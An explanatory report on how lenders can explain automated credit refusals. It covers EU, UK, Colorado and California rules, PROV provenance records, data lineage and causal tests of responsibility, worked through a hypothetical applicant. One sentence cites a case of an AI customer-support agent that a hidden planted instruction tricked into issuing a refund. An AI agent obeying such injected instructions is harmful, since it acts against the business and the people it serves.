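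### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts a further duty on the firm that takes the decision. Article 86 applies when a decision based on the output of a high-risk AI system significantly affects a person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can obtain an explanation from the deployer, the organisation using the system, of the system's role in the decision procedure and the main elements of the decision. The Act classes most systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk.

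Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated, so it could cover an underwriter's refusal of Dana's application after a score of 57.3. The lender would have to explain that the score had prevented automatic approval and sent the application to the underwriter, and it would have to give the main elements of the underwriter's decision. Article 86 adds nothing if other EU law already gives the person a right to an explanation, so the GDPR governs many fully automated refusals.

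Article 86 may not cover a refusal based on a fixed rule. The Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, and the 43% limit is such a rule. On the original figures, Dana's lender could therefore argue that it had not relied on an AI system. If Dana instead earned $5,349 and was refused because of the score threshold, Article 86 would probably apply, assuming the lender had derived its model from data on past loans. Dana would then have different rights with the same lender and nearly the same debt ratio.

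The right in Article 86 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. That year, EU legislators agreed on amendments, part of the Digital Omnibus package, that postponed the high-risk rules for uses such as credit scoring to December 2, 2027. Article 86 is not in the postponed chapter, but it depends on that chapter's definition of a high-risk system. The right therefore appears to take effect in practice on December 2, 2027, although the drafting leaves some room for argument.

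### Explaining the process as well as the model

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and the Alan Turing Institute offered a broader list in their guidance *Explaining Decisions Made with AI* (2020). It describes six types of explanation:

- Rationale: why the system reached its result.
- Responsibility: who developed and ran the system, and whom to contact for a human review.
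- Data: what information went into the decision, and how.
- Fairness: what the organisation did to avoid bias.
- Safety and performance: what it did to make the system accurate and reliable.
- Impact: how it considered the system's effects on people.

Only the rationale explanation is mainly about the model's reasoning. The responsibility explanation is entirely about the process, and the other four concern how an organisation chose its data, tested the system and monitored it, though they can also include facts about one person's case. For Dana, a responsibility explanation would identify the bureau that calculated the score of 655 and the lender's staff who set the 43% limit, and a data explanation would show which of them supplied the debt figures. The ICO put the guidance under review after the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed UK law on automated decisions, so the list is a useful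 guide to what to include but not a settled account of UK requirements.

### Colorado's law from January 2027

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in 2024, but it never took effect. In May 2026 the state replaced it with *Senate Bill 26-189*, which the National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026) describes as narrower and more practical. The new law applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027, in areas including lending, employment, housing, insurance and public benefits.

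The act covers an automated output that "materially influences" a decision, meaning that it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for instance by scoring, ranking or limiting the options. This applies even if a person makes the final choice. The 43% rule would probably qualify, because the act's definition of automated technology does not require AI, though it excludes calculators and some spreadsheets. The bureau score is harder to classify, because it changed nothing on Dana's original figures but clearly affected the outcome at an income of $5,349.

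The act does not cover technology used for fraud prevention, so a lender whose fraud check stopped Dana might not have to disclose anything under it. It also does not cover a tool that only summarises a file for an employee, as long as the tool produces no score or recommendation that materially influences the decision.

Within 30 days of an adverse decision, the lender must describe the decision and the technology's role in it in plain language. It must also tell the person how to find out the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data the system used. The developer must give the lender the information it reasonably needs to do this. Either may withhold trade secrets but must say that it has done so. Unlike European law, the state law does not require them to show the secret to an authority.

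The act does not expressly require reasons, so a notice could explain that software had compared Dana's finances with a fixed limit but leave out which ratio failed. Federal credit law would still entitle Dana to that information. A lender can combine the federal and Colorado notices, but the combined notice must contain everything Colorado requires. It should therefore name the debt-to-income ratio, explain the software's role and tell Dana how to find out more.

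A refused applicant can also ask how to obtain and correct inaccurate personal data, but this right does not cover scores, predictions or opinions. If the missed payment were an error, Dana could have that record corrected but could not directly demand a different bureau score. The correction could affect the decision only if someone reran the later steps. On an income of $5,349, removing the missed payment would raise the bureau score to 700 and the lender score to 56.8, which would send the application to an underwriter.

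The person can also request human review, to the extent that it is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have authority to override the decision, be trained for the task, consider the available primary evidence, and not default to the system's output. The act requires that the reviewer have access to the principal factors behind that output, so a reviewer who sees only "655" for Dana's bureau score could not meet the standard for that score.

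The Colorado Department of Law filed draft rules in August 2026. According to the privacy law blog Byte Back (2026), the draft would extend duties to "midstream developers", firms that build one company's tool into another, which is a common position in a pipeline. It would also bar human reviewers from using automated decision tools in their review, according to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*. The department revised the draft in October, but the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, still objected. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked for a narrower presumption about when a system materially influences a decision and for at least twelve months to comply.

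The department has since adopted final rules. PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that they extend the definition of financial services to loan servicing and debt collection and specify when a company may decline a request for human review. The August provisions on reviewers and midstream developers therefore indicate the department's thinking but may differ from the final requirements.

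Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce these disclosure duties. Until 2030, the attorney general must generally give a company 60 days to fix a curable violation before suing, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. Dana could complain to the attorney general but could not sue the lender under the act for a missing explanation.

California's new rules also take effect on January 1, 2027, but they cover only technology that substantially replaces human decision-making (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). If a manager understands a hiring score, weighs it with other information and has authority to reject it, the employer could fall outside California's rules but still be covered by Colorado's.

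### Who must explain, and what

For a lending pipeline like Dana's, the duties compare as follows. The California row is for businesses that its privacy law covers.

| Law | Who must explain | Steps covered | Required content |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The lender | The component that refused, or both the score and the human review after a gray-band referral | Specific principal reasons |
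| US Fair Credit Reporting Act | The firm that used the report or score | The bought report or score | Its source and, if a score was used, the score and its key factors |
| GDPR | The lender for its own solely automated decision, and the bureau if the lender draws strongly on its score | Each firm's own automated processing | The procedure and principles actually applied, and which personal data the firm used |
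| EU AI Act, Article 86 (apparently from December 2027) | The lender, as deployer | Decisions based on a high-risk AI system's output, even if a person takes part | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Colorado SB 26-189 (from January 2027) | The lender, with information from the developer | Automated outputs that materially influenced the decision | The decision, the technology's role, how to request details of the system and data, and the rights to correction and review |
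| California rules (from January 2027) | The business using the technology | Automated outputs that substantially replace human decision-making | On request, the system's purpose, how it processed the person's data, its output and how the business used it |

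## Recording what each step did

All the duties described so far apply after the decision. Dana's lender has 30 days to send its notice, and a regulator or court may ask about the refusal much later. By then the bureau will have updated Dana's file, and the lender may have retrained its model or changed its limits. The lender's ability to explain the refusal therefore depends on what its pipeline recorded at the time.

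### The PROV model

In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, adopted a general format for provenance called PROV. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) builds it from entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a form, a file or a score. An activity, such as calculating a score, takes place over time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's work, and can be a person, an organisation or a running program.

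A provenance record links these with named relations. The names are in the past tense because PROV describes what happened, not what should happen.

| Relation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| used | An activity began to use an entity |
| wasGeneratedBy | An activity finished producing an entity |
| wasDerivedFrom | An entity came from another entity, which influenced it |
| wasAssociatedWith | An agent had a role in an activity, sometimes following a plan |
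| wasAttributedTo | An agent bears responsibility for an entity |
| actedOnBehalfOf | One agent acted for another, which keeps some responsibility |

Because an entity has "fixed aspects", a car in Boston and the same car after a drive to Cambridge may be two different entities, as Moreau and Missier point out. Likewise, Dana's bureau file on the day of the application is a different entity from the same file a month later, so a record that points only to "Dana's bureau file" does not identify which version the bureau scored.

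### Dana's refusal as a PROV graph

The listing below uses PROV's own notation and leaves out the lines that declare each activity and agent and give the times. It also assumes that the lender took Dana's monthly debt payments from the application form, which had not been specified until now.

```
entity(form, [ex:income="5000", ex:debt_payments="2300", ex:months_in_job="8"])
entity(bureau_file, [ex:balance="8000", ex:limits="10000", ex:months_since_missed="6"])
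entity(bureau_score, [ex:value="655"])
entity(debt_ratio, [ex:percent="46"])
entity(lender_score, [ex:value="51.1"])
entity(rules_v3, [prov:type='prov:Plan', ex:max_debt_ratio="43"])
entity(refusal)

used(bureau_scoring, bureau_file)
wasGeneratedBy(bureau_score, bureau_scoring)
used(ratio_calculation, form)
wasGeneratedBy(debt_ratio, ratio_calculation)
used(lender_scoring, bureau_score)
used(lender_scoring, debt_ratio)
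used(lender_scoring, form)
wasGeneratedBy(lender_score, lender_scoring)
used(rule_check, debt_ratio)
wasGeneratedBy(refusal, rule_check)
wasDerivedFrom(refusal, debt_ratio)

wasAssociatedWith(bureau_scoring, bureau)
wasAssociatedWith(rule_check, rule_engine, rules_v3)
actedOnBehalfOf(rule_engine, lender)
wasAttributedTo(rules_v3, credit_policy_team)
```

Tracing the graph back from the refusal leads to the rule check, then the debt-to-income ratio, then the application form. The lender's score is also in the graph, but no path leads to it from the refusal. The rule check followed version 3 of the rules, which the credit policy team is responsible for.

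The graph has no path to the bureau's file either, which supports a lender's claim that it used nothing from the credit report to refuse Dana. If the lender had taken the $2,300 from the bureau, the graph would also contain the line `used(ratio_calculation, bureau_file)`, and the lender would have to give Dana the separate disclosure about the report.

### Provenance of a decision and lineage of data

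Data engineers more often keep lineage, which describes how datasets and fields feed one another, regardless of the applicant. A common format is OpenLineage, an open standard built around datasets, jobs (programs that process data) and runs (single executions of a job). According to OpenLineage's *Understanding and Using Facets*, a system can attach the source code version, database query, dataset version and owner to these elements.

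Lineage can also track single columns. OpenLineage's *Column Level Lineage Dataset Facet* separates direct links, where a column's value goes into the output, from indirect ones, where a column affects the output without supplying its value, as in a filter or an if-then condition. In Dana's pipeline, the lender score depends directly on the debt-to-income ratio, but the final verdict depends on the ratio only through the condition "if above 43%, deny". Someone who traced only the direct links would miss the rule that led to Dana's denial.

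Suppose the lender finds that a faulty import dropped a digit from some applicants' incomes. Lineage shows which columns, models and reports are downstream of the fault, but not what income the lender held for Dana or whether the 43% rule fired in her case. Dana's PROV graph records both, but it doesn't show how many other applicants the fault affected.

Lineage can also contain links that never existed. Obuchowski, Moravec and colleagues explain in *Toward More Precise Lineage* that OpenLineage traditionally assumes that every input to a job feeds every output. If a lender's job turns applications into scores and, separately, marketing data into a mailing list, the lineage implies that the marketing data fed the scores, which could mislead a discrimination inquiry. They propose letting a job's metadata list its actual links, including data that one job passes directly to another without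 storing it. They call the proposal experimental, and OpenLineage's *Lineage Job Facet* already documents the part that covers jobs.

### Why-, where- and how-provenance

Database researchers have a finer vocabulary for tracing a single result. Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan (2009) explain it in *Provenance in Databases* with the example of an invented travel portal. One table lists each agency's home city and phone number, and another lists its tours. BayTours, an agency based in San Francisco, offers a cable car tour there and boat tours in Santa Cruz and Monterey.

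The why-provenance of a result row is a collection of sets of input rows, where each set is enough on its own to put that row in the result. If someone asks for the phone numbers of agencies with boat tours, BayTours qualifies through its agency row plus the Santa Cruz tour, or through its agency row plus the Monterey tour. BayTours would stay on the list if either one of those tours were deleted.

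How-provenance also records how the rows combined, written as a polynomial. Rows that the query needed together are multiplied, and alternative ways of getting the result are added. Suppose a query lists every city where an agency operates, including its home city, with the agency's phone number. If a is the BayTours agency row and c is the cable car tour row, the San Francisco result has the polynomial a² + a·c. The a² term means that the query used the agency row twice, once for the city and once for the phone number, which why-provenance does not record.

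Where-provenance identifies the cell from which a query copied a value. HarborCruz, another agency with a boat tour, appears in both the agencies table and the tours table. A query can copy the name from either table and return the same output, but the name's where-provenance is the cell in the table the query used.

For Dana, the query might list everyone whose debt-to-income ratio is above the limit or whose lender score is below the threshold. Dana qualifies on both grounds, so the why-provenance has two sets, one containing the ratio and the 43% limit and the other containing the score and the threshold of 55. In the PROV graph of what actually happened, the refusal traces back to the ratio but not to the score. If an underwriter's screen shows eight months in the job, where-provenance traces that figure to the entry on Dana's form, where a correction would have to begin. Dana's 46% ratio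 has no where-provenance because the lender calculated it rather than copying it.

These methods cannot explain Dana's refusal if the lender's database lists only approved loans, because the refusal is then a missing row. Explaining a missing row takes a separate technique called why-not provenance, which *A DBMS-independent approach for capturing provenance polynomials through query rewriting* (2025) mentions. The paper also notes that the polynomials do not capture aggregation, such as adding up the payments on all of Dana's debts to reach $2,300. Cheney and colleagues show that two queries that always return the same results can have different why-, how- and where-provenance if they are written differently, and that only the smallest sufficient sets of rows stay the same.

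### Explainability-by-Design

A provenance graph is not something to send to a loan applicant. Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design*, describe how to turn one into sentences. Under their method an organisation plans its explanations while it is building the system, so that nobody has to reconstruct a decision after a complaint. The work goes in this order:

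1. Requirements. An expert, perhaps a lawyer, lists the explanations that the law or the business calls for. For each one the expert sets the minimum content and writes a sample text. One requirement in the credit card case comes from the GDPR. Its sample text tells the applicant that an automated scoring system used the application and a credit score from a credit reference agency.
2. Provenance templates. An engineer draws small pieces of PROV graph with blanks in them. One template links an entry in the electoral register to the firm that supplied it, and leaves the identity of both blank. The running system logs the missing values, and software later fills them in.
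3. Queries. For each explanation, the engineer writes a query that pulls the necessary facts from the finished graph. One query starts at the decision, follows the derivations back through any number of steps and collects every credit record it reaches.
4. Generated sentences. The engineer turns the sample text into a grammatical outline with variables, and a language program completes it. The result might be "Your credit score was impacted by" followed by the records found. A setting for the audience turns "your" into "their" for the bank's staff.
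5. Validation. The people concerned judge whether the explanations suit their readers and meet the original requirements.

The main system sends data about each decision to a separate service, which builds the full graph only when someone asks for an explanation.

Huynh and colleagues chose fixed outlines over generative AI because legally required explanations must not mislead, and generative models can produce false statements. Language models have improved a great deal since then, but a lender can still check a few dozen fixed outlines before sending any of them, which it cannot do with text that a model writes anew for each applicant.

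They tried the technical part of the method, steps 2 to 4, on two cases. A credit reference agency helped devise the first, in which a bank rejects a credit card application after buying a credit report. A local education authority helped with the second, in which software matches children to schools and parents want to know why their child didn't get into their first-choice school.

| | Credit card | School places |
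|---|---|---|
| Explanation requirements | 7 | 4 |
| Sentences | 34 | 12 |
| Provenance templates | 11 | 7 |
| Queries | 11 | 4 |
| Sentence outlines | 22 | 11 |
| Engineers' time | 29.6 person-days | 3.2 person-days |
| Time per sentence | 6.5 hours | 2 hours |

The total for the credit card case, which came first, includes some of the time spent building the explanation service. The school case reused that service and, with small changes of wording, the two audience settings. Huynh and colleagues therefore regard two hours per sentence as the better guide. They even regard it as an upper bound, because the engineers had no graphical tools.

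Two hours looks closer to a lower bound for a lender starting out. The engineers were three of the paper's authors, and they worked on simulated pipelines. They estimated their time from the dates of the first and last saved changes and the share of their week that each spent on the project. The total excludes legal analysis, validation and connecting the service to a real decision system, and that connection could easily be the largest task in a bank with old software. Eight people from the credit agency and four from a school admissions team gave very favourable feedback on quality, but none of them had been refused credit or a school place.

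The engineers had to go back and revise earlier work 13 times, sometimes because the provenance had not captured a fact needed for a sentence in the explanation. They could add the field and run the case again because it was a simulation, but a lender that discovers the gap after refusing Dana can't do that.

### What a decision record needs

The questions people ask are a good guide to what to record. *XABPs* (Fettke, Fournier and colleagues, 2025), a paper on explaining automated business processes, lists questions about a single run: why the case took a certain path, why the system escalated it, why it went to one team and not another, and why it ended as it did. For a lending pipeline, answering these means recording roughly the following.

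| Item | Dana's entry | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Input values as the lender saw them, with their sources | Income $5,000 and debt payments $2,300, both from the form | Shows what the lender acted on, even if someone corrects the data later |
| Versions of models and rules | Bureau formula, lender model, rule set 3 | Lets someone run the case again |
| Limits and thresholds in force | 43%, 55 and 60 | Shows how close the case was, and to which limit |
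| Intermediate scores | Bureau score 655, lender score 51.1 | Connects the bureau's work with the lender's |
| Each step's verdict, in order | Rule denied, thresholds not applied | Identifies the component from which the legal reasons must come |
| Reason for any referral | None (with $5,000 of card debt paid off: score of 57.3 in the gray band) | Explains why a person became involved |
| Reviewer, and what the reviewer read | None | Gives the source of the reasons for a human refusal |
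| Time of each step | Date and time | Ties every value to the version then in use |

A free-text reason from the reviewer belongs in the record as well, though how far to trust it is a separate problem.

Solozobov's *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) surveyed more than 25 log formats and found that none covers model outputs, rule evaluations, the boundaries between systems and human overrides together. Machine-learning tools log predictions and rule engines log rules. PROV has no place for a reviewer's motives or the quality of a decision. Open Policy Agent, a widely used rule engine, logs the input, the result and the policy version, but nothing about a model's prediction or a human override. Flowable, a workflow product, records slightly more about the rules, keeping the version of the decision table, the rules that fired, the input values and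 the start and end times.

Solozobov's format puts everything about a decision in one record. When a pipeline mixes models and rules, a full record has to include how their results were combined, for example by letting one override the other. When a person overrides the system, the record must contain both outcomes, the person's role and the rationale. The evidence that the format would work at scale comes from published speed tests of similar logging systems, not from a lender's use of it.

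The law is less specific than the table above. Article 12 of the EU AI Act, one of the rules postponed to December 2027, requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 12*, sets minimum log contents for only one kind of system, a category of biometric identification. The Act gives no specific guidance on which data other high-risk systems should record, as the appliedAI Institute notes. The logging duty also may not cover Dana's refusal, since the 43% rule may fall outside the Act, so a lender could log its scoring model perfectly and keep no record of the rule.

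### Records held by several firms

Dana's lender can record that it received a score of 655, but the file and the formula behind that number belong to the bureau. PROV allows for this with bundles, which are named sets of provenance statements whose own provenance can be recorded. The bureau could issue one bundle and the lender another, and anyone with access to both could join them if both firms used the same identifier for the score. Solozobov's format similarly has a place to record upstream decisions, including which system made each one and how the later step used it. None of the literature Solozobov reviewed treats this link between systems as a separate requirement.

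At a minimum, the lender should keep the bureau's report number, the version of the score and the date. These records help only if the bureau also keeps Dana's file as it stood on that date. A bureau that overwrites its files every month could not show how it arrived at 655. The AI Act does not close this gap, because it requires the provider of a system to keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control", according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*.

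### Privacy, retention and volume

A good decision record contains detailed information about a person's finances. Solozobov recommends replacing personal data with hashes, which are short codes computed from the original values. If someone later produces an original value, the lender can check it against the hash. But Dana's notice has to rest on the actual ratio, and the lender can't recover 46% from a hash, so it still needs to keep the real figures somewhere with tighter access. Hashing also gives weak protection to a number with few possible values, because anyone with the hash can try them all.

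Making the record tamper-evident can also conflict with European law, which may require a firm to erase personal data. Solozobov's format chains the records together, so altering an old one breaks the chain. The paper's suggestions include storing the data separately from the chain and revoking the encryption keys when the data must be erased.

Article 19 requires logs to be kept for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Six months is short for credit decisions. If Dana waited eighteen months for the missed payment to stop counting and then applied again, a lender that had kept its logs for only six months could no longer compare the two applications.

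Firms that handle many decisions may be tempted to record less about each one. Solozobov proposes three levels of detail, chosen according to risk and traffic. The lightest keeps little more than an identifier, the type of decision, the output and the time. For Dana that would mean "denied" and a date, which is useless for a notice, so any refusal that carries a duty to give reasons needs the fullest level. A firm may also lose detail without choosing to. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate with OpenLineage*, Google's lineage service skips column-level information when a single message contains more than 1,500 column links. The jobs that combine the most fields are therefore the most likely to have no column lineage.

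### How records go missing

Default settings are one cause of missing records. Camunda's *History for DMN Decisions*, the manual for an older version of a rule engine, states that the engine saves a decision's inputs and outputs only when the operator has set its history level to FULL. At any lower level, the rules still run but leave no history of the decision. A record can also include a field that carries no information. OpenLineage has a flag for columns whose contents a query has masked, but Presto's *From Tables to Transformations* (2026) reports that Presto, a database query engine, currently always sets it to false.

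Changing a limit without a version number does more damage, because the record still looks complete. Suppose that a week after refusing Dana, the lender raises its debt-to-income limit from 43% to 50%, and an employee types the new figure over the old one. Dana's record contains the ratio of 46%, the lender score of 51.1 and the word "denied", but no version of the rules. Two weeks later, a colleague writing the notice compares the record with the current settings. The ratio is within the 50% limit but the score is below 55, so the colleague concludes that Dana was refused because of the score, and lists the low bureau score and the short time in the job as reasons. The figures in the notice are correct, but the reasons are false, and the notice omits the ratio, which US law requires the lender to name.

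With Solozobov's format, which stores a hash of the settings in force, the colleague would see that the settings had changed since the refusal. The colleague could not work out the old limit, though, unless the lender had also kept the old settings file.

### What happened and what mattered

Even a complete record doesn't show how much each recorded fact counted. Moreau and Missier warn that when an activity uses one thing and produces another, the second does not necessarily derive from the first. Their example is a painter who mixes a colour and never puts it on the canvas. In PROV, whoever writes the record must decide which derivations are real. In Dana's graph, the calculation of the ratio used the form, which includes the eight months in the job, although they have nothing to do with the ratio. The graph also gives no weight to the derivations that are real. The links from the lender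 score to the bureau score and to the ratio look the same, although the bureau score accounted for more than twice as much of Dana's gap to the approved applicant as the ratio did.

Suppose the lender's software applied both the rule and the score thresholds to every application, then combined the results. The record of Dana's refusal would link to both results and, through the score, to the bureau's file. A query like the one in the credit card case would return her card balance and missed payment, and Dana would read that these had affected her credit score. That would be true, but the rule would have led to her refusal even with a perfect score.

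Huynh and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not explain how models work internally, and suggest adding the results of tools such as SHAP to the graph. They also suggest simulating altered cases and comparing the provenance of each with that of the real case. For Dana, that would mean rerunning the application without the 43% rule, which the lender can do only if it kept the inputs and versions of every step.

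## Finding the steps that decided the outcome

In Dana's record, the 43% rule is the only step that refused her, but her lender score was also low enough for a refusal. The record alone does not show whether the score mattered, and the tests lawyers and computer scientists have developed for such cases give different answers.

### The rule trace

A rule trace starts from a conclusion and works back through the rule that produced it, the facts that matched the rule's conditions, and any earlier rules that produced those facts. Seneviratne, Capuzzo and Van Woensel (2025), in *Explainability-Driven Quality Assessment for Rule-Based Systems*, built one for a loan example much like Dana's. An applicant called Alex owes $2,000 a month on an income of $5,000. The trace runs from "not eligible" to a rule against debt-to-income ratios of 35% or more, then to Alex's ratio of 0.40, and then to the debt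 and income figures behind it. Dana's trace would follow the same path as the PROV graph of her refusal, with the rule's condition and the calculation spelled out:

```
Conclusion: refused
  Rule: deny if debt-to-income ratio > 43%   (rule set 3)
  Fact: debt-to-income ratio = 46%
    Calculation: monthly debt payments / monthly income
    Facts: payments = 2,300 (form), income = 5,000 (form)
Not applied: score thresholds (lender score 51.1)
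```

Even this is better than reading the last entry in a log, which may only record the program that sent the letter. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes an AI customer-support agent tricked by a hidden instruction into paying a refund. The agent made the decision one step before it issued the refund, so blaming the step that issued it would be a mistake.

Alex's case is easy because Alex fails only one rule. Dana's trace shows which rule fired, but not whether Dana would still have been refused without it.

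### The but-for test

Under the usual legal test, A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. A lender with good records can apply this test by replay, which means rerunning the recorded application through the same versions of every step with one thing changed. Two steps can refuse Dana automatically, so there are four combinations to run.

| 43% rule | Score thresholds | Result for Dana |
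|---|---|---|
| On | On | Refused |
| Off | On | Refused, because 51.1 is below 55 |
| On | Off | Refused, because 46% is above 43% |
| Off | Off | Not refused |

The but-for test gives the wrong answer here. Switching off either step alone changes nothing, so the test counts neither as a cause, yet with both off she would not have been refused. Her case is an overdetermined denial, one that would have stood even without one of the steps behind it. Benefit rules produce many of these. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) encoded the eligibility rules for US food assistance and found that 2,176 of the 3,108 combinations of circumstances that led to a denial did so for at least two reasons, though this counts combinations, not applicants.

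Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *FunnelAudit*, measured how much the but-for test can miss in recommender systems where nine search methods nominate films or products, a merging step combines the nominations, and a ranking model picks ten to display. For 258,809 cases in which an item did or did not appear, they replayed every combination of components switched on and off, which took 512 replays for nine components and 1,024 for ten. They counted a component as responsible if switching it changed the outcome, either alone or after other changes that had left the outcome the same. Switching off one component at a time found only 0.36% to 7.45% of the responsible components, depending on the dataset and the merging method. Recommenders use overlapping search methods on purpose, so the test would probably miss less at a lender with two or three steps, but overlap would still be the reason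 for what it missed.

The result of a replay also depends on what "switching off" a component means. Li and colleagues fix in advance which components an auditor may change and what replaces each one, and they recompute every later stage after a change. Switching off Dana's thresholds is simple, but switching off the bureau leaves the lender's formula without an input, so the result depends on the substitute the lender chooses.

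### Pre-emption: the cause and its backup

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses a well-known example from philosophy in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it otherwise. The but-for test wrongly implies that Suzy's throw was not a cause, because the bottle would have shattered without it. This is a case of pre-emption, in which one cause produces an effect before a backup cause can produce the same effect.

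To deal with such cases, Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a theory of actual causation, meaning what caused one particular event. They describe the situation as variables linked by equations, then apply the but-for test under altered conditions. Versions of the theory differ in which alterations they allow. Under the 2015 version, an analyst may hold other variables at the values they actually had but may not give them new ones. If the analyst holds fixed that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle and removes Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Removing Billy's throw doesn't save the bottle, whatever else stays fixed.

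Dana's pipeline stopped at the rule, so the thresholds never refused her. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the rule, nothing refuses her, so the rule is a cause. If we remove the thresholds instead, the rule still refuses her, which makes the thresholds a backup, like Billy's rock.

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar refusal by an imaginary bank, which checks men's credit scores and rejects everyone else outright. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and is rejected. Changing only her credit would not help, and neither would changing only her gender, because she would then fail the credit check. SHAP tends to split the blame roughly evenly between her gender and her credit. Actual causation holds fixed the fact that Alice never failed a credit check, and so identifies her gender as the cause.

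If Dana's lender instead applied both steps to every application and refused any that failed either one, her case would resemble another of Halpern's examples, in which lightning and a dropped match are each enough to burn down a forest. Under earlier versions of the theory, the lightning and the match are each a cause, but under the 2015 version each is only part of a cause that consists of both.

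The four replays give the same results for both kinds of pipeline, so only the record of what ran can distinguish a backup from a joint cause. Halpern and Pearl's original paper, *Causes and Explanations*, makes the general point that a model must include some variable whose value depends on which cause actually operated. In Dana's record, that variable is the entry "thresholds not applied". *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) builds this check into an auditing system for teams of AI agents and robots. The system first discards any command whose effect never reached the harmful outcome, then tests the remaining commands by replay.

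### Degree of responsibility

Actual causation only classifies an event as a cause or not a cause. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* adds a degree of responsibility, 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that cause. Anything that is not a cause has degree 0. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters must switch before any one vote is decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 win, every winning vote is already decisive, so each winning voter's degree is 1.

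For Dana, switching off one step makes the other decisive, so k is 1 and each step has a degree of 1/2. That is right if the pipeline applied both steps. If it stopped at the rule, the rule keeps its 1/2 and the thresholds drop to 0, as Chockler and Halpern give Suzy 1/2 and Billy 0. Li and colleagues' method uses the same formula but depends only on outcomes, so it would give both steps 1/2 in either case.

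The 1/2 for a cause that beat its backup is open to dispute. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) notes that Suzy's degree rises to 1 if the analyst may consider a situation in which Billy throws and misses. The 2015 version of the theory also never changes other variables, which leaves nothing for k to count. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating failures in teams of AI agents, concludes that the measure no longer applies. Du and Chen keep the measure by dividing 1 by the sum of the number of parts in the cause and the number of variables held fixed. With two joint causes and nothing held fixed, each cause gets 1/2. With the rule alone as the cause and the inactive thresholds held fixed, the rule again gets 1/2.

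Du and Chen point out that these numbers need not add up to one, so they are not shares of the blame. In the version of the case where Dana scores 57.3 and an underwriter then refuses her, a score of 60 would have prevented the refusal, and so would a different decision by the underwriter. The score and the underwriter's decision therefore each have a degree of 1.

Redundant rules also lower each other's degree of responsibility. If the lender added a requirement of twelve months in the current job and applied all its steps to everyone, Dana would fail three tests, and the 43% rule's degree would fall from 1/2 to 1/3 although the rule itself had not changed. Halpern calls the definition "admittedly" naive and considers alternatives, such as halving the degree for each extra change or giving variables different weights. The original definition still matches human judgment fairly well. *Explanation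 in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of social science research, describes an experiment in which it predicted how people assign responsibility within a group better than a simple but-for model did.

When the record is incomplete, Chockler and Halpern calculate a degree of blame by averaging the degree of responsibility over the possible situations, weighted by their probability. Suppose an auditor thinks it equally likely that Dana's pipeline stopped at the rule or applied both steps. The rule's degree of responsibility is 1/2 in both cases, so its degree of blame is also 1/2. The thresholds' degree of blame is 1/4.

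### Sufficient and contrastive reasons

So far the candidates for blame have been steps. Researchers in formal explanation, who prove statements about a decision system by logic, usually work with facts about the person. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, define two kinds of reason, given here in terms of a refusal:

- A sufficient reason is a smallest set of the person's facts that forces the refusal, whatever the other facts are.
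- A contrastive reason is a smallest set of facts such that, if those facts could change and all the others stayed the same, some change would avoid the refusal.

"Smallest" here means that no fact can be left out of the set.

The lender's part of the pipeline has three inputs: a debt-to-income ratio of 46%, a bureau score of 655 and eight months in the job. Suppose Dana's long-term loans keep the ratio from falling below 37%. The 46% ratio is a sufficient reason for refusal by itself, because the rule refuses it whatever the other inputs are. The bureau score and the time in the job together form another, because even at a ratio of 37% they give a lender score of 65.5 − 14.8 + 4 = 54.7, which is below 55.

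To avoid the refusal, Dana has to undo both sufficient reasons by changing the ratio and either the bureau score or the time in the job. A ratio of 37% would send her to an underwriter if her bureau score were 658, which gives exactly 55, or if she had nine months in the job, which gives 55.2. The contrastive reasons are therefore {ratio, bureau score} and {ratio, time in job}.

A hitting set of a collection of sets contains at least one member of each set. Ignatiev and colleagues prove that the contrastive reasons are the minimal hitting sets of the sufficient reasons, and vice versa. In Dana's example, the contrastive reasons are {ratio, bureau score} and {ratio, time in job}. Their minimal hitting sets are {ratio} and {bureau score, time in job}, which are the two sufficient reasons. It follows that a fact appears in some sufficient reason if and only if it appears in some contrastive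 one, as *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states.

The relation is a useful check, because reasons are easy to overlook. Ignatiev and colleagues give the example of a small decision tree that predicts whether a user will read or skip something. The tree predicts "skip" for anything long, and also for a short follow-up by an unknown author. For a short new item by a known author, they give "short and new" as the only sufficient reason for "read". But "short and by a known author" is also sufficient. We can find it from the hitting sets, because the prediction changes if the item becomes long, or if it becomes both a follow-up and by an unknown author.

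### Steps and facts can give different answers

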